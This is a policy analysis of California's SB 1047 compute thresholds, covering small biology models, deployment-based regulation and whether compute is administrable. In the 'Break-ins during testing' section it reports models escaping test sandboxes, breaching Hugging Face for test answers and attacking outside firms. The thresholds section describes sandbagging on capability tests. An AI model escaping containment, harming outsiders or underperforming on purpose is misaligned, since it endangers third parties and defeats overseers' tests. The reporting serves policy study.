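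Transformer also suggested covering models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as the spring version of SB 1047 did. Such a clause would now have to specify how much inference compute the comparison allows. A reasoning model that scores 20 percent on a benchmark with little inference compute and 80 percent with a hundred times more could be covered or exempt, depending on the amount allowed.

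## Small specialized models below the thresholds

Newsom's veto message warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones SB 1047 covered. A specialized model needs less compute because it only has to learn a narrow task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, whereas developers of small general models reduce compute by using better methods or copying a stronger model.

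Newsom wrote that such models "may emerge", but he didn't claim that any existed in September 2024. He also wrote that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection therefore depends on whether a small specialized model could cause a critical harm, whether any existing one could, and whether a law that excluded small models would make people less careful.

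Biology is the best field in which to look for risky models below the thresholds, because the legislature listed biological weapons among the critical harms and biologists already build powerful models with little compute.

### How much compute biology models use

AI tools for biology learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences. Some predict a protein's three-dimensional structure, and others propose new proteins with a chosen shape or function. The largest are language models that treat a protein or a stretch of DNA as a string of letters.

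Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in a guide to the federal government's AI Action Plan, gives 2.25 × 10^24 for Evo 2, a genome model from February 2025. The guide calls Evo 2 the largest biology model and "double the size" of ESM3 Large, a commercial protein model from 2024. The table assumes this means double the training compute. The costs are based on the October 2026 transaction price for H100s and 16-bit arithmetic.

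| Model | Training compute | How far below 10^26 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 44-fold | $4.3 million |
| ESM3 Large | about 1.1 × 10^24 | 90-fold | $2.1 million |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 170-fold | $1.1 million |

None of these models comes close to either of SB 1047's thresholds. Even at the highest H100 rent in the earlier table, Evo 2's training run would have cost about $19 million. Narrower tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are smaller still. Epoch AI finds that they use about a tenth as much compute as the top protein language models.

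The same analysis finds that the compute used to train the largest biological language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. If growth continued at that rate from Evo 2, a biology model would reach 10^26 operations in early 2028. Estimates of the growth rate range from 2-fold to 6-fold a year, so the date could fall between 2027 and 2030. SB 1047 might therefore have eventually covered biology models, but only the very largest.

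### Could any of them cause a critical harm?

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead says that most of these tools present limited risks. People mostly fear that a chatbot will help a novice do what experts can already do, whereas the worrying biological tools might help an expert do something that nobody has done before, so a small model could in principle be more dangerous than a large one. Halstead also points out that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI, so a tool matters only if it makes an attack easier or worse. SB 1047 similarly counted only the risk that a model itself added.

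The broadest survey comes from the research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the survey found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. More than 60 percent of the Red tools are open source, so anyone can download copies that nobody can recall. Zakaria adds that developers can build many such tools with modest compute.

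A Red rating is a reason to investigate a tool, but it falls well short of a finding that the tool could cause mass casualties. The assessors scored each tool's capabilities, maturity and availability, but an attacker would still have to turn a design into a working weapon. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine were also more skeptical of the models themselves. Their report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models had a limited ability to predict pathogenesis, the process by which a microbe causes disease.

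The Center for Health Security goes further than either, arguing that some biology models pose risks "on par with frontier systems" and deserve federal testing, though it thinks very few currently do. One of its scholars carried out the safety evaluation of Evo 2, one of the leading candidates.

Newsom's forecast that small, specialized models might become as dangerous as the models SB 1047 targeted has therefore held up fairly well. At least one respected group of specialists puts a few small biology models in the same class as the targeted ones. If the group is right, the thresholds would have missed these biology models by a factor of 40 or more. Newsom also said small models might become even more dangerous than the targeted ones, but none of these assessments shows that a small model is more dangerous than the largest general ones.

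Villalobos and Atanasov, who maintain Epoch AI's database of biology models, reported in 2025 that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 such models had any safeguards against misuse. Most of the models may not need any, and the most capable ones tended to have more safeguards than the rest.

### Whether a novice can use them

A dangerous tool that only a few hundred experts can operate adds less risk than one that anybody can use. Halstead judged that novices were unlikely to succeed with biology tools because they would need both scientific knowledge and programming skill. He expected that general AI systems would eventually remove that barrier by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results in plain language.

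RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) have since tested the first steps of this in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, giving seven leading language models the ability to browse the web and run software. Many models scored around 80 percent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all of them did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could operate the two tools in the study, but most couldn't do so consistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data. More detailed biological instructions didn't reliably help. When a task looked risky, the leading proprietary models often refused, or the companies' filters blocked them.

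These results suggest that general models already supply some of the missing expertise, though not dependably. The results cover only the early stages of a design project, so they give little evidence about whether a novice could finish one. However, general models are fairly clearly moving toward supplying more of that expertise. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an OpenAI model from June 2026 that, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design projects. A user with access to such a model might not need the original tool.

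The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group whose members include the leading AI companies, argues that combining AI agents with biological tools may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. General models could let more people use existing biological tools and help experts design things that were previously out of reach. Harvard's Belfer Center expects easier access to be the more immediate danger and AI-assisted design to be the more serious one in the long run.

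### What the protein-design results add

Two recent experiments, both on useful proteins, show how general and specialized models now divide the work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed working binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets (eWeek, *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 2026). Claude did this by installing and running open-source biology models.

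Three months later OpenAI tried to do more of the work with a general model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code, and that the first laboratory experiment found evidence of binding to all five targets. GPT-6.2 proposed the proteins' three-dimensional structures, but specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, reported 19 percent.

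The two rates come from separate experiments, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, the gap supports Newsom's premise that a specialized model can match or beat a far more general one at a narrow task. On a second task, redesigning the parts of small antibodies that bind to a target, 128 of OpenAI's 182 new sequences worked.

The advantage of specialized models may not last. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of protein design, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. But 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the test's requirements, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet checked those designs in a laboratory. If general models overtake specialized ones in biology, the most capable biology model will again be a large one and the compute threshold will be more likely to cover it, but the small models will be no less dangerous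 than they are now.

SB 1047 would have addressed part of the risk from combining general models with specialized tools. It defined a "post-training modification" to include giving a covered model access to tools, and it required the developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests accounted for such modifications. The developer of a covered general model would therefore have had to consider what the model could do with a biology tool, even though the tool itself was exempt. If the model chose and ran the tool for a novice who then caused mass casualties, a court could well have found that the model "materially enabled" the harm.

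The bill would not have applied to an expert who used the tool without help from a covered model, or to a novice helped by a general model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

### Looking for a parallel in cybersecurity

The closest example for hacking is GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's specialized model for computer security. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* mentions it alongside a similar model for biology. It is a weaker example because its name suggests that OpenAI adapted it from the general GPT-5.4, so it is probably not small. If GPT-5.4 had been a covered model, SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to consider the dangers of adapting it in this way.

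General models have also become much better at hacking without being specialized for it. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI called the model family "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". Those models could find software flaws but could not attack well-defended targets on their own, which their successors can now do. Attackers have also used cheap open models, but these are not necessarily specialized.

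The difference probably comes from the training data. Hacking draws on programming, planning and reading documentation, skills that developers train into general models anyway because customers pay for them. Protein and DNA sequences are a small part of a general model's training data, so a model trained mostly on these sequences can compete with a fraction of the compute. Newsom's objection is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, the other kind of misuse named in the bill.

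### A separate threshold for biology

President Biden's executive order addressed this problem by also requiring developers to report any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations. SB 1047 borrowed the order's general threshold but left this one out.

The lower threshold covered few models at first. Halstead counted three public models that seemed to exceed it: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific text. Epoch AI thought the threshold probably didn't apply to Galactica, because biological sequences made up less than half of its training data. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. At the growth rate since 2021, a model trained with 10^22 operations would have a successor above 10^23 in less than two years.

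The order's lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left a large gap. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens, and that public databases hold roughly 7 billion protein sequences. At an average of 300 letters each, with one token per letter, those sequences would come to about two trillion tokens, or a fifth of the total. A developer could therefore include all of them in such a model's training data without triggering either of the order's thresholds.

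Halstead expects compute to be a less reliable proxy for risk among biology tools than among chatbots because biology tools do such different things. Hooker cited xTrimoPGLM-100B as a model that might be covered unnecessarily. A narrow tool trained with a tenth of the compute of the largest protein models could fall below 10^23 and still have one of the capabilities that worry biosecurity experts. A threshold of 10^23 would have covered Evo 2 and ESM3, which 10^26 missed, but it would still have covered some models unnecessarily and missed some risky ones.

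An alternative design, based on RAND's ratings, would have assessors judge each tool by what it can do, regardless of its size. Halstead proposes that governments do this regularly, using published papers. It would take more work than counting operations, but it could single out the 13 Red tools without covering the 29 that needed no immediate action.

SB 1047's duties would have fit these tools poorly in any case. A company can test a chatbot by checking whether it helps people do things experts already know how to do. Testing whether a biology tool can produce a new danger might mean creating that danger, which Halstead considers risky and expensive. Many developers of these tools are academic groups for whom an annual audit would be a serious burden. Halstead would rather require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders, a rule that would apply no matter which model,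 if any, produced the design.

### What SB 1047 could reach below its thresholds

The state agency that could revise the compute threshold from 2027 could not have solved the problem by copying the executive order. The California Legislature instructed the agency to make the definition fit models that pose a significant risk of critical harm, but gave it no power over the $100 million cost threshold. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^23 operations, Evo 2 would have exceeded it but fallen more than $95 million short of the cost threshold. At the October 2026 transaction price, $100 million buys about 5.3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the agency could not have covered models trained with much less compute than that.

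Only the bill's whistleblower clause dealt directly with small models. It protected warnings about them even if the employer had broken no law, and it extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who helped assess the risks of covered models.

The bill's whistleblower clause bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, so protection for someone working on a small model depended on what else the employer had trained. In a post about its work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI describes GPT-4b micro, a miniature version of GPT-4o specialized for protein engineering. Scientists used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells, and the new versions raised markers of that change more than 50-fold in the laboratory. If OpenAI had also trained a covered model, the clause would have protected an employee who reported that a future model of this kind was dangerous.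 It would not have protected a researcher at a university that trained only biology models.

A warning would not have triggered any of the bill's other duties. The attorney general could have published it or passed it to the governor, but could not have used SB 1047 to make the developer test or withhold a model below the thresholds. The state might have learned about a dangerous small model through the clause, but only if someone inside a company the clause covered had already noticed the danger.

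### The false sense of security

The bill's supporters replied that missing some dangerous models is no reason to exempt the largest ones. Mowshowitz, writing after the veto, found it absurd to reject safety rules for big models because they didn't also apply to small ones, especially since Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's chilling effect. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping the field open to startups. He also quotes Michael Cohen, who suggested starting with bigger models and expanding the law later. All three doubted that Newsom would have signed a broader bill.

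They may be right about Newsom's motives, but that doesn't settle whether the objection is sound. Heim and Koessler give a more useful answer in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accepting that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks and leaving those risks partly to other rules.

That answer fails if a law on large models makes the other rules less likely. Newsom's warning counts against the bill only if people would believe that SB 1047 had dealt with dangerous AI and neglect other protections as a result. It also matters how much they would neglect them. Suppose that covered models account for 60 percent of the risk of critical harm and that the bill would cut their part of it by a third, lowering total risk by 20 percent. To cancel that gain, complacency would have to increase the risk from other models by half. These numbers are invented, but complacency would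 have to be severe to outweigh the bill's benefit unless small models account for most of the risk or the bill does very little about large ones.

Newsom offered no evidence of a false sense of security, and the history of biology tools gives him only modest support. Halstead complains that policymakers concentrated on chatbots and did little about biology, and notes that the European Union's AI Act left biology tools out. That neglect could reflect a false sense of security, but it was already happening before SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk. The officials who first chose 10^26 operations as the threshold for general models also set a separate threshold for biology in the same sentence.

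## Newsom's objection that the bill ignored how a system is deployed

In his veto message, Newsom also criticized SB 1047 for covering too much. He said the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

The argument has three premises:

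- SB 1047 treated models alike, however people used them;
- it therefore placed heavy duties on harmless uses of large models;
- the environment, decisions and data involved in a use show how dangerous it is.

If these claims are true, a law should base its duties on how people use AI rather than on how much computing went into a model.

### What the bill required developers to consider

SB 1047's definition of a covered model did ignore deployment. It mentioned only computing operations and cost, so a model that summarized memos and one that ran a power grid had the same status if developers used the same amount of computing to train them.

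The duties of a covered developer took more account of deployment. The California Legislature required security measures "appropriate in light of the risks" and tests that allowed for later modifications, such as access to tools. Before ordering a shutdown, a developer had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure, which is hard without knowing who relies on the model. The central duty was to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks, and a model with little ability to cause a critical harm would have needed few safeguards.

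Newsom's remark about basic functions is less accurate. The duties fell on a model's developer and did not increase with the number of functions the model had, so they burdened a basic function only if the model did nothing else. A developer that had tested and secured a covered chatbot could let customers use it to correct spelling without writing another protocol. A law firm that paid for the chatbot had no duties unless it fine-tuned the model enough to become a developer itself.

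Where a system is deployed, what decisions it makes and what data it uses are good signs of some risks. A model that controls a power grid can do great damage by mistake, and one that reads medical records can leak them. But these factors are poor signs of deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon can question a general chatbot at home, without giving it sensitive data or any decision to make. A criminal can also use the chatbot to plan a cyberattack on a power plant, which is a high-risk environment, even though nobody has deployed the chatbot there. For these critical harms, a model's capabilities matter much more than the sector its developer sells it to.

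### Does risk belong to a use?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case than the veto message does. They argue that, with a few exceptions, one cannot meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. If one request in 10,000 came from a criminal, that would block the other 9,999 too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of harmful sites,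 which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. They wrote that information about making pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse help with all bioengineering to be sure of refusing the attacker.

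This is a good argument against expecting a model to recognize every bad user, but a weaker one for the claim that the model's abilities don't matter. A model that writes a phishing email adds little to what a criminal could do alone, but one that reliably guided a novice through the laboratory work would supply much of what the novice lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI could help with those steps, and general models have become better at biology since they wrote. SB 1047 accounted for their point about pathogen recipes on the internet by excluding public information.

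Some of their recommendations resemble the bill. They want red teams to warn early of what attackers could do with new models, and they want outsiders to lead this work because a developer has little reason to look for misuse it cannot prevent. SB 1047 required tests for dangerous capabilities, but it left them to the developer and had outside auditors check only compliance.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, applied the argument to SB 1047 in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor. The motor's manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter about an earlier draft of the bill, Ng predicted that if manufacturers were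 liable for every misuse, they would close or make motors too small to be useful.

The final bill required a developer to take reasonable care, not to provide a guarantee. A court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated risks, and how its precautions compared with those for similarly powerful models. The analogy also understates what a model might contribute. A motor is a small part of a guided bomb, and its buyer still needs explosives and a guidance system. A sufficiently capable model could design a weapon, explain how to build it and correct the builder's mistakes.

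Bengio (2024), defending the bill in Fortune, compared it to safety rules for cars, electrical appliances and houses. Those examples partly favor Ng, because they are finished products with known uses. Ammonium nitrate is a closer parallel, because farmers use it as fertilizer, but some governments restrict its sale because a few people have made bombs with it. Restricting an ingredient makes sense when misuse would be disastrous and banning the misuse would not stop someone planning it.

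The California Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* favored prohibiting certain applications and punishing bad actors over regulating models. For critical harms, such prohibitions would add very little, because acts like killing people with a pathogen are already serious crimes. Use-based rules work best on hospitals, banks and employers, which regulators can find and which have a lot to lose.

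In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some precautions belong with the model and others with the system or the place where people use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the same division from the viewpoint of safety engineering. In downstream safety, engineers assess a system for a particular use, such as a self-driving car for certain roads, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models mostly concerns upstream dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. SB 1047 addressed upstream dangers, and Newsom faulted it for not considering how a system is deployed.

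### A large summarizer and a small hospital model

Suppose a company trains a general model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it only as a service that summarizes published court opinions. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, training it in 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $570 million, so SB 1047 would cover the model, while Newsom's three factors would exclude it.

Whether covering the service is a mistake depends on what the underlying model can do. If the company trained the model on a broad range of text, it may also have extensive abilities in virology and programming, with only the surrounding software limiting it to court opinions. A thief who copied its parameters would get those abilities, as might a customer who found a way around the software. The company could also start selling the same model as a general chatbot next month. The bill's security and testing requirements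 would be justified for such a model. If the model could only summarize, covering it would be over-inclusion, though few companies would spend $570 million on one that limited.

Newsom's factors would also give an odd result if the service summarized medical records instead. The rule would apply because the data would be sensitive, but the chance of someone using the model to build a weapon would be about the same.

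Now suppose another company trains a model with 10^22 operations, for about $19,000, to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Two hundred hospitals use it, and each sees 50,000 emergency patients a year. If the model wrongly gives low priority to one patient in 100,000, and each of those patients dies as a result, its mistakes kill 100 people a year. The model meets all of Newsom's criteria, but its training used only one ten-thousandth of the compute in SB 1047's threshold.

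These deaths probably would not count as a critical harm. The nearest category, harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, required conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and an ordinary screening error is unlikely to qualify. The patients would not necessarily have been safer with a larger model, because the bill required developers to test for critical harms and had no requirement about medical accuracy.

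The hospital case is therefore mainly an argument for an additional law. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted SB 1047 with Colorado legislation requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, complained in Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 did not address bias and deepfakes. The bill left room for such laws by stating that its duties applied in addition to those under other laws. Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

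The table adds an attacker who uses a large chatbot at home, and one of the small biology tools that worry biosecurity specialists.

| Case | SB 1047 | Newsom's three factors | Main harm at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model sold only for summaries | covered | not covered | critical harm after theft or misuse |
| Small model that ranks hospital patients | not covered | covered | wrong decisions about patients |
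| Large chatbot misused at home | covered | not covered | critical harm |
| Small biology tool on a researcher's computer | not covered | not covered | possibly critical harm |

### Duties that no use could remove

Newsom's objection is partly right because several duties did not vary with risk, although the care a developer owed did. All developers of covered models needed a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly audit. They had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, review it each year, and keep the protocol and audit reports for five years after the model left commercial and public use. While the model remained in use, a senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

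A developer would still have had all of these duties even if its tests showed that its model could not cause a critical harm. The shutdown plan and the first round of tests are reasonable for the company that sells summaries of court opinions, because nobody knows in advance what such a large model can do. A fifth annual audit is much harder to justify if the model has passed every test.

Audits and paperwork would probably have cost little compared with training. If they cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), five years of them would come to $10 million, less than 2 percent of the cost of the $570 million training run. Still, the legislature could have avoided much of this expense by suspending audits for a model that passed its tests, until the developer gave it new abilities or tools. The limited duty exemption in the bill's spring version, which a developer could claim before training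 or after testing the finished model, had a similar purpose. Limiting the exemption to tested models would have made developers' claims easier to check.

### Break-ins during testing

A rule based on deployment does not apply while a developer is still testing a model. In 2026 several models broke into other organizations' computers during tests.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched code packages, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the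 test. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three outside organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Another kept attacking a company even after recognizing that its systems were real, while the newest model stopped. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*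 (2026), Google has reported a similar case in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test.

None of these companies reported damage close to the scale of a critical harm. But the incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone deploys it, and that its developer may not notice for some time. Anthropic found all three of its cases in late July, though the earliest dated from April.

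SB 1047 would have applied earlier than a deployment rule, because it would have required a safety protocol to be in place before training and to cover the risks of both developing and operating the model. OpenAI's on-call staff would at least have had written shutdown conditions to consult on 27 June, though they might still have judged that the activity did not meet them.

The bill also had a gap in how it covered testing. It required developers to assess a model for critical harm only before releasing it or putting it to other use, and its ban on using a dangerous model did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". A prosecutor could have argued that a hacking test with an open internet connection was not reasonable, but the bill did not define the term. But the duty to report incidents within 72 hours had no exception for testing. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July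 and published them on 30 July. Under SB 1047 it would have had to tell the attorney general by about 27 July if the failures had "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

All of this assumes that the models met the thresholds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on the incidents don't include the models' training compute, so the incidents support starting a developer's duties before deployment but don't support setting the threshold at 10^26 operations.

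They also give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behavior, so the same model was more dangerous in the laboratory than when customers used it. The context that mattered was a developer's own test environment, which is missing from Newsom's list.

The European Union now faces this problem under its AI Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing a model on the market, so it is unclear how it applies to models in testing. The European Commission maintains that developers' duties begin with the main pretraining run. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the act's research exemption covers testing. As of 6 December the Commission was still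 assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January.

### Too much and too little

Newsom objected both that SB 1047 burdened harmless uses of large models and that it missed dangerous small ones. The law firm Linklaters lists these as separate concerns. Both can be true, just as a rule requiring sprinklers in buildings above a certain height can cover an empty silo and miss a crowded nightclub.

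The two objections are harder to reconcile as advice to a legislature. When Newsom warned about small models, he assumed that some models are dangerous because of what they can do, but when he objected that the bill ignored deployment, he assumed that danger depends on where people use them. A researcher could run a risky biology tool on an ordinary computer, using public protein data and making no decisions about anyone's life. A regulator applying Newsom's three factors would miss that tool, as SB 1047 would have. To catch it, the regulator would have to test what the tool can do, as SB 1047 required for models above its thresholds.

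A legislature could satisfy both objections by requiring capability tests for models of every size and adding rules for sensitive uses. Such a law would cover far more developers than SB 1047, including many universities and startups, and Newsom warned against curtailing innovation in the same veto message. He did not explain how a broader law could avoid doing so, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses training compute to determine which models it covers.

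## The defense of the thresholds as crude but administrable

Most defenders of SB 1047's thresholds granted that training compute is a poor measure of danger, but argued that a legal threshold also has to be administrable, meaning companies and officials can apply it easily and get the same answer. A more accurate measure is of little use if regulators can take it only after the harm is done.

If duties begin before training, developers need a threshold they can check before training, and other people must be able to verify the result. A developer shouldn't be able to stay below the threshold without giving up capability. The threshold should also spare companies that are unlikely to build a dangerous model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler list six features that suit compute to this job:

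- it tracks risk;
- developers can measure it easily;
- they can't easily circumvent it;
- they can estimate it before training;
- outsiders can verify it;
- it rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small developers.

Only the first feature concerns risk. The other five would make a threshold easy to administer even if compute were unrelated to risk, so the defense still depends on compute predicting capability at least roughly.

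### Checking before training

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, training will take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. The developer knows before renting any chips that the model will cross the compute threshold, and it would do this calculation anyway to plan its budget. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the developer can't test its ability to help with a weapon.

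Governments can also use scaling laws to prepare for advances in AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when scale drove progress, regulators could see which companies were planning large training runs by tracking scarce chips and energy. They could then use scaling laws to estimate roughly how large an advance to expect. Both advantages shrink as developers get more capability from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

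### Verifying the total

Cloud companies already bill their customers by the chip-hour, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that anyone with those bills can estimate the operations performed. On the chip from the earlier example, 69 million chip-hours amount to 10^26 operations if the chips average 40 percent of their maximum speed, 5 × 10^25 at 20 percent, and 1.5 × 10^26 at 60 percent. The bills therefore give the total to within a factor of about three, which is enough to tell that a run crossed the threshold if it was far above it, but not if it was close.

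The California Legislature built on this in SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, payment method and purpose of any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request.

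These checks would have worked best on companies that rent all their chips from one supplier. A company like Google, which trains models in its own data centers, has no outside supplier to keep the records. A developer that split a run between two cloud companies might not have used enough computing at either to trigger the checks. Transformer dismisses the worry about hidden training, arguing that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying brazenly to the government. That seems right for established American companies but is less reassuring about developers abroad. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that verification is fundamentally harder for AI development than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

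Honest developers may also disagree about what to count. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes compute as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect training compute to become steadily harder to define. They ask whether a developer should count compute spent on an experimental training method that added no capability, and whether all the compute used to run a model becomes training compute if the model keeps learning after release. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a much more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a second model below the threshold, and ask whether the second model should be covered because of its origin.

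A regulator could answer each of these questions by rule, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept. But different states might answer them differently, and companies would have reason to prefer whichever method kept them below the threshold. SB 1047 left nearly all of these questions open, so it would have been harder to administer than its defenders' general case for compute suggests.

### The price of staying below

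How much capability a developer would lose by staying below the threshold depends on how far above it the developer had planned to go. If the relationship that Mertens and colleagues found (ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2) holds near 10^26 operations, a model that would have scored 50 percent loses the following by shrinking to the threshold:

| Planned training compute | Score after cutting to 10^26 |
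|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 49% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 44% |
| 10^27 | 31% |

A developer just above the threshold could therefore avoid SB 1047 with almost no sacrifice, while a company trying to build the best model in the world could not. The first developer's avoidance would do little harm, since its model would be about as dangerous as others the law already exempted.

The calculation assumes the developer changes nothing else. Distillation, better data and longer reasoning can make up for lost training compute. Heim and Koessler classify better algorithms as natural progress rather than circumvention, which is fair to developers, but a dangerous model below the threshold goes untested whether its developer was making progress or avoiding the rule.

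### Compute and its rivals

Few critics wanted no threshold at all, so compute has to be compared with other measures. The table's risk ratings come from Heim and Koessler, who call their ranking a first pass and did not rate revenue or research spending.

| Measure | When someone can measure it | Who can measure it | Cost | How closely it follows risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | estimate before training, total afterward | developer; cloud companies can check | low | medium |
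| Capability tests | during or after training | developer, or outsiders with access to the model | high if thorough | medium to high |
| Risk estimates | before training, but with great uncertainty | specialists relying on judgment | high | high |
| Number of users | after release | company offering the model | low | high for some risks, low for others |
| Company revenue or research spending | every year | company and its accountants | low | indirectly |
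| Composite index (effective compute) | after training | developer, or outsiders with its data | medium | medium to high |

The "medium" rating may be too high for compute, since the same paper elsewhere calls it a very crude proxy. But compute is the only measure in the table that is available before training, cheap to measure, and tied to the particular model.

Capability tests track risk more closely than compute does, but they are a poor way to decide which models a law covers. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Even for school mathematics, there are several competing tests. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal score could also train its model to do badly on the test while keeping the skill. This is called sandbagging, and it has no equivalent for compute, because a developer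 has to actually use less compute to stay below a compute threshold.

A threshold based on user numbers suits harms that grow with the audience. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which makes sense if the concern is what a platform shows to the public. But a biological attack could need only one user, and a thief who stole an unreleased model would not appear in its user count.

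Heim and Koessler suggest that researchers might one day express effective compute as a composite index, which would combine results from a fixed set of benchmarks into one number. They liken this to gross domestic product per person. But nobody has agreed on which benchmarks to include, and a company might have to reveal trade secrets to let an outsider check its figure. They advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

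### Regulating the developer

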